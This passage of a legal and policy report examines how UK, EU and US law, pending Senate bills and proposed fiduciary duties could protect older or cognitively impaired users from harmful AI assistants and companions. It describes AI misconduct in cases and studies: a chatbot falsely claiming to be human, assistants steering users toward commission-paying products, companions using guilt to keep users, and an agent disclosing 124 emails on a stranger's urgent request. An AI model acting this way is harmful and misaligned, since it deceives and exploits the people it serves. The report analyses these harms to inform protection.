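The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the law firm AWO examined four imagined cases under UK law. One was the companion that shifts its user's politics. In the others, a wellbeing assistant misses a user's worsening mental health, a personal assistant makes purchases and investments against the user's interests, and a legal assistant gives wrong advice on housing or benefits. Tech Policy Press reports that an effective route to compensation was difficult to find in all four cases.

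The personal assistant is close to version A, and Ruth would face most of the same obstacles in Britain. No statute deals specifically with AI assistants, and stricter rules often apply only above a threshold. For example, an assistant counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so one sold for "emotional support" probably doesn't count. Under data protection law, Ruth could find out in general terms how the company uses her data, but not why the assistant recommended this annuity. It is also unclear what standard of care a developer must meet.

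Ruth would also have to notice that something had gone wrong. According to the analysis, relying too much on an assistant may weaken a claim, because the law can require people to have taken opportunities to limit their losses. That is particularly harsh on someone with a failing memory, who needs protection because she relies on the assistant.

Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, is more hopeful about claims for negligent misstatement, which can make an adviser liable for purely financial loss. He argues that chatbot providers owe users a duty of care in such cases. He reads two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions as making the extent of that duty depend largely on what the provider represents its chatbot as able to do. A chatbot presented as an "intelligent assistant" might have to match a human secretary. In his view, a general disclaimer should not remove the duty, just as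 it would not for a person who gave detailed medical advice for a fee.

A secretary does not normally recommend annuities, though, so this standard might not help Ruth unless the developer had promoted its assistant for financial advice. Wong found only one decision directly on the point, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 because its chatbot gave wrong information. He accepts that few individuals would find it worthwhile to sue a company such as OpenAI.

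### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help with Ruth's annuity.

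Courts consider a product's foreseeable use and the specific needs of its intended users when deciding whether it is defective. This would help a user of an AI companion sold for dementia care more than a user of a general chatbot. Developers cannot exclude liability in their terms of service.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses, which would help a family in the position of the Adams estate. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

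But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and developers will probably argue that a chatbot's reply is only information. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A claimant could answer that the column was the same for every reader, whereas a companion bases its replies on what the user has just told it. The claimant could then argue that a companion has a design fault if it assures a confused man that it is human.

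## New statutes and proposals for a duty of loyalty

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed, but legislators and legal scholars have proposed rules that developers would have to follow from the start. The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* is the American bill closest to the concerns of undue influence law. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026.

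The bill has little time left to pass. At the end of August, LegiScan's tracking page, *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026), listed only one action, the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. There seem to be no reports of a committee vote since then. If the bill has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

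Bills about children have moved faster. The same committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Another committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act, which would ban some chatbots for minors, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*.

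### High-stakes decisions and the warnings they trigger

Most of the Senior Chatbot Protection Act would protect users of any age, despite its title. It would cover companies that make general chatbots available in the United States, but would exempt software that gives only predetermined or "contextualized" replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. An insurer's chatbot that could only answer questions about the insurer's annuities might therefore be exempt.

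The bill's central term is "high-stakes decision". A decision has to meet three conditions:

1. The person makes it under uncertainty, and it affects her health, safety, financial security or independence.
2. It may have significant or irreversible consequences.
3. It concerns health care, estate planning, guardianship, moving or investing money, or giving out account details.

Estate planning includes making a will, creating a trust, granting a power of attorney and naming beneficiaries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could add decisions of similar importance. Ruth's annuity clearly meets the definition, but Thongbue Wongbandue's trip to New York does not because travel is not on the list, even though the trip affected his safety.

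Developers would have to use reasonable methods to recognise when a user is getting advice about her own high-stakes decision. The chatbot would then have to tell her that it is not a licensed professional, that the conversation is not legally privileged, and that she should not rely on its information alone. It would also have to suggest checking with "an appropriate trusted individual, caregiver, or licensed professional" before acting.

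The subject of the conversation triggers this warning, whether or not Ruth shows signs of impairment. But the bill requires only a warning at this point, so the assistant would not have to check that she understands the annuity or wait a day before sending the money.

The suggestion to check with someone else is also much weaker than what courts mean by independent advice. In version B, the person Ruth trusts may be the nephew who wrote the assistant's instructions. In version A, the licensed professional could be an insurance agent who earns money from the same sale. Adding "with no stake in the decision" would fix most of this.

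Some rules would apply to every conversation. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is AI at the start and, in a long exchange, at "reasonably regular intervals". It could not falsely claim to be human or a licensed professional. Big sis Billie's assurances to Wongbandue that it was human would have broken the second rule, whatever he was deciding.

### Manipulative design

Developers would also have to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from using deceptive or manipulative practices that:

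- encourage excessive reliance or prolonged use
- take advantage of age-related cognitive limits, such as memory impairment, or of limits related to social isolation
- discourage users from seeking help from relatives, carers or professionals
- encourage users to put the chatbot ahead of real relationships and activities
- keep urging users to stay after they have tried to leave
- use guilt, distress or fear to keep users from leaving or cutting down

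The last two items describe what De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye to companion apps. The items on outside help and real relationships address isolation, which also concerns courts because an isolated person has nobody to contradict the influencer. The bill overlaps considerably with undue influence law, but it mostly concerns the user's relationship with the chatbot, while courts look at what somebody gained from that kind of relationship.

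| What courts look for | Nearest rule in the bill | What the bill may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable person | No taking advantage of age-related cognitive limits | Impairment with another cause, such as a head injury at 40 |
| Isolation | No discouraging outside help | A relative who isolates the user and also controls the assistant |
| Affection or coercion | No guilt or fear about ending a conversation | Guilt or fear about refusing to buy something |
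| Haste | No specific rule | A false deadline for a purchase |
| An unexplained benefit | No rule | The developer's commission |

The rule on cognitive limits is broad enough to fill some of these gaps. If an assistant invented a deadline because Ruth could not remember what she had already agreed to, the FTC could argue that it was taking advantage of her poor memory. The lack of a rule on benefits is a more serious problem, because a developer could repeat every required notice, politely let users leave, and still recommend whichever annuity paid it the most.

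The list would not prohibit chatbots intended to reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship". This exception protects people who enjoy talking to a companion they know is software. However, the bill does not define "benign", and the exception depends partly on the developer's intent. It should not cover a companion that reduces loneliness by making its user feel guilty about going out.

### Ages, records and penalties

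The bill would require developers to report serious incidents every year, with the users' ages where known. It states that this duty does not require them to collect, infer or verify anyone's age, which avoids creating a register of older users but would make the statistics incomplete. The reports would not show how many of those users had MCI or dementia. The FTC "may", but need not, define which incidents count, and the reports would mean little until it did.

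The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* would let a developer keep or share conversations about high-stakes decisions only for reasons such as providing the service or preventing fraud. Users could agree to other purposes for ordinary conversations, but not for these. The summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office suggests that clear consent would allow more, but the bill's text is stricter. The stricter rule suits people with failing memories because it does not depend on consent they may not have understood.

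Another privacy rule would give users an easy way to delete their conversation history. But anyone who knew Ruth's password, such as her nephew, could then delete the best evidence of what the assistant had told her. A short delay before permanent deletion, with a notice to Ruth, would reduce this risk.

The FTC would enforce the rules, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation of the consumer protections. Before acting on a first violation, it would normally have to give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The company would avoid a penalty if it did so and certified that the violation would not recur. This grace period would not apply in cases of intentional deception, a substantial risk of imminent harm, or repeated violations.

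State attorneys general could also sue and seek compensation for residents. Users would get no new right to sue, but the bill preserves every existing claim and "presumption", which would include the presumption of undue influence.

Most of the consumer protections would begin 180 days after enactment, although the FTC would have a year to write the rules on how notices look and how often they appear. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 18 months to write voluntary guidelines on older users, after consulting older people and carers with experience of chatbots.

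Senator Mark Kelly promoted the bill at a Senate hearing on AI fraud a week after introducing it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the bill a positive step at the hearing, according to *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, from Kelly's office. Kelly and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wrote to the leading AI companies to ask how they protect older users and whether they know how many they have.

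### A bill to study the problem first

Kelly had introduced a more modest bill on 24 June with two Republicans, Rick Scott and Roger Marshall. Under the U.S. Senate's *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the National Institute on Aging would ask the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to study how AI affects people aged 65 and over. The study would have to cover benefits, such as help with everyday tasks, as well as financial exploitation, overreliance and the reinforcement of delusions. It would also have to account for differences in cognitive impairment.

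The bill would impose no duties on developers. It went to the Senate's health committee and will lapse on the same day as the other bill if Congress does not pass it. The chief executive of the American Psychological Association supports the bill. According to the Senate Aging Committee's *In Case You Missed It* (2026), the association argues that AI is reaching older adults faster than researchers can measure the effects.

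That is a fair description of the research on dementia, but the proposed study is small. It could cost at most $2 million, from existing funds, and the report would be due within a year of enactment. That budget and deadline would allow a review of published research but probably not new trials, and few trials with impaired users have been published. The bill would also require the Institute to encourage new research, but it sets aside no money for this.

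### Can a notice help someone who forgets it?

The Senate bill relies heavily on notices, as do the state laws already in force. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users at the start of an interaction that the companion is not human, though they need not give this notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

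California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. But any user injured by a violation, adult or minor, can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation and for lawyers' fees.

Neither law mentions cognitive impairment, and California's "reasonable person" standard fits impaired users as poorly as the ordinary customer standard in product liability law. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that developers have had to follow the Act's transparency rules since August 2026. But they need not tell people they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant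 person. Under the Act's preamble, however, developers should consider age and disability when a system is also meant for vulnerable groups.

Ruth's assistant may not count as a companion, since both state laws target software that imitates a human relationship or meets social needs. More state rules may follow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

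Repeated notices can help users who forget, because a new notice does not rely on memory. Their timing matters more than their number. Wongbandue's whole conversation was so short that a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. A notice when he asked for Billie's address would have been more useful.

The notice also has to make sense to the user. Repeating the letters "AI" would not have helped Wongbandue's wife, who had to ask what they meant. A notice saying "I am a computer program, and nobody will be at that address" would have been much clearer.

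Even a user who understands the notice may not feel or act differently. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites an experiment in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after being told it was not. He argues that people can grow attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, and that labels may even deepen their trust in it. His main concern is therapy chatbots and mental illness, not dementia, so his argument is a reason to test notices on impaired users rather than evidence that notices fail. Such tests should also look for distress, because a woman who keeps forgetting that her companion is software might be upset each time she learns it again.

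The notice tells Ruth that her assistant is software, which she may already know, when she needs to be told that its developer earns a commission.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act goes beyond notices and prohibits some AI systems outright. One of its rules, Article 5(1)(b), is about people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator has to establish three things:

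1. The system exploits such a vulnerability.
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
3. It causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "objective or effect" mean that a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. EPR, a European network of disability organisations, notes that harm to another person also counts, so a chatbot that led a man with dementia to hurt his wife could break the rule.

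The European Commission has published guidance on each element. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is probably lawful if it works transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other legislation. The guidance gives scams and predatory targeting as examples of exploiting a vulnerability.

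Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the factors that regulators should weigh, including how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The inclusion of financial harm matters for people like Ruth, because the EU's new product liability rules do not cover purely financial losses.

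If Ruth lived in Europe, the outcome in version A would depend on whether the assistant exploited her age or impairment. Losing most of her savings to an unsuitable annuity would probably be significant harm. But if the assistant recommended the annuity just as strongly to healthy 40-year-olds, the developer could argue that it was not exploiting either. The case against the developer would be much stronger if the software had learned that forgetful users agree more readily after several reminders and had pressed them harder, even if no employee knew it was doing this.

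The same difficulty arises with Billie, because the chatbot flirted with a Reuters reporter much as it had with Wongbandue. A regulator might do better with Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques whether or not the victim is vulnerable. According to Wiggin, a British law firm, the guidance includes chatbots that impersonate other people among its examples of systems that could be illegal.

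The harm threshold may also miss slow damage. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental state over months of seemingly trivial conversations. A regulator would find it hard to identify which message caused the harm, as it would if an assistant slowly taught a woman to distrust her daughter.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Fagan, 2026, *Article 5 and the EU AI Act's Absolute Red Lines*). The European Commission noted in a 2026 report that member states were still choosing their authorities and that the rules for enforcing the prohibitions would apply only from 2 August 2026. Four months later, no regulator seems to have announced a fine for exploiting vulnerability. It is too early to infer much from that, but nobody yet knows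 how strictly authorities will interpret "exploit".

### From information fiduciaries to AI fiduciaries

Scholars who favour a fiduciary duty start with the conflict of interest that the Senate bill does not address. In 2015, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries". He argued that because these companies hold so much personal data, they should owe their users duties similar to those a financial adviser owes clients.

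The proposal interested legislators but never became established law. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, explain that it suited online platforms poorly because a social network serves many users whose interests conflict, and seldom carries out a task for any one of them. Other critics pointed out that a network's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from advertising.

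Marks argues that fiduciary thinking was sound but that platforms lacked three things it requires: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Using an AI assistant often involves all three. Ruth handed over her bills for a clear purpose, and she may no longer check them because she trusts the assistant.

Marks would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the company that offers such a system. The duty of loyalty would prohibit self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. The company could not use its terms of service to escape these duties. Their extent would depend on how the system presents itself.

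A proposal from Stanford is narrower. In August 2026, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argued for a duty of loyalty on companies that build or offer AI agents, starting with finance and health care. The companies would have four obligations:

1. Disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. Stop the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
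3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses.
4. Get the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want more than disclosure because a disclosure helps only people with the time, attention and skill to evaluate it. A user may never see the options an agent rejected. They also worry that an agent with access to many accounts could infer cognitive decline that the user never mentioned. Under their third obligation, a company could not sell that inference to an advertiser without the user's informed consent.

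The two proposals would treat this report's two main examples differently:

| | Marks | Genasci Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | When a system cultivates the trust that people place in an adviser, agent or companion | When an agent acts for the user with authority she delegated |
| Who would create it | Courts, case by case | Congress |
| Ruth's annuity, version A | The commission could be a forbidden kickback | The company must disclose it and may not steer her against her interests |
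| Big sis Billie | Exploiting emotional reliance could break the duty | Probably not covered, because Billie had no authority to act for anyone |

Marks believes courts can start now, because they have long recognised fiduciary relationships in new settings by looking at the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to do this through the law of agency, which requires the user to have direct control over the company's actions. Both can be right, because a fiduciary duty can exist without that control, as in *Bundy*, where a bank owed one to its customer. An American court could reason in a similar way about Ruth, but each ruling would come after a loss and depend on one user's history. With a statute, developers would know the rule in advance.

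Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of his AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would create an FTC register of agent providers and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider the draft's future uncertain. They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, because they do not expect private lawsuits to be enough.

### Can software be loyal?

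Cheong and colleagues doubt that today's AI agents can do what a fiduciary must do. They give reasons for each of four duties:

| Duty | Why an AI agent may fail |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Training and hidden instructions can favour the provider. In one test of 23 models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents |
| Disclosure | A model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer |
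| Care | There is no professional standard for a competent agent, and an agent may fail at a task it managed the day before |
| Obedience | An agent may not know whose instructions it is reading. One disclosed 124 emails after a stranger called the request urgent |

Most of these are good reasons not to treat the software itself as a fiduciary, but both Marks and Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on companies, which have money to lose and can refuse a commission. Technical progress may reduce the errors but will not remove the conflict of interest, since a more capable model can also be better at selling.

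Another part of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it and the one that built the assistant may all shape what Ruth reads, and she may have a contract with only one of them. Cheong and colleagues propose letting courts shift the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence, and having developers keep logs that show whose instructions prevailed. Such logs would help in version B, where the case depends on the nephew's instructions.

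They also want developers to state plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries. This disclosure is honest and would help many users, but a developer could use it as a defence while still earning the commission.

### Scope, cost and competing duties

A broad fiduciary duty could cover almost every chatbot, because people ask general chatbots about everything from recipes to wills, but a narrow one leaves out companion chatbots that only talk. The Stanford proposal follows American pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. An assistant could then owe Ruth loyalty when it handles her money but not when it recommends a film. This is sensible for financial decisions, but people like Wongbandue would need another protection, such as the rule against chatbots claiming to be human.

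Developers may object that loyalty is expensive, since commissions and advertising can pay for free assistants. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint, yet they operate under such duties. That answers the claim that loyalty is impossible but not the worry about price. Many people cannot afford the fees that lawyers and doctors charge, and a free assistant may be the only help a poor pensioner has with her letters.

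Loyalty to one user can also conflict with duties to other people. An assistant should not help Ruth deceive a creditor, even if she wants it to. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty might ignore its provider's safety rules. *Regulating AI Companions*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of Noam Kolt, who wants agents to serve interests beyond those of a single user. Human fiduciaries already work within such limits. For example, a lawyer must be loyal to a client but may not help him commit fraud.

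The conflict with the user's own freedom matters more for people with cognitive impairment. Fiduciaries are often said to act in a person's "best interests", and a developer could read this as permission to overrule an unwise choice. Erickson argues that the assistant should be an adviser, not a moral authority, so it can warn a user about the risks of vaping and still answer his question. A duty that mainly prohibits self-dealing avoids most of the problem. It would stop the developer from profiting at Ruth's expense while leaving her free to buy an annuity that her family thinks foolish.

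Such a statute would also have to specify whom the assistant must be loyal to. In version B, the nephew set up the account, so a rule that protected "the user" might protect him. The assistant should owe the duty to the person whose money or health is at stake, even if somebody else opened the account and wrote the instructions.
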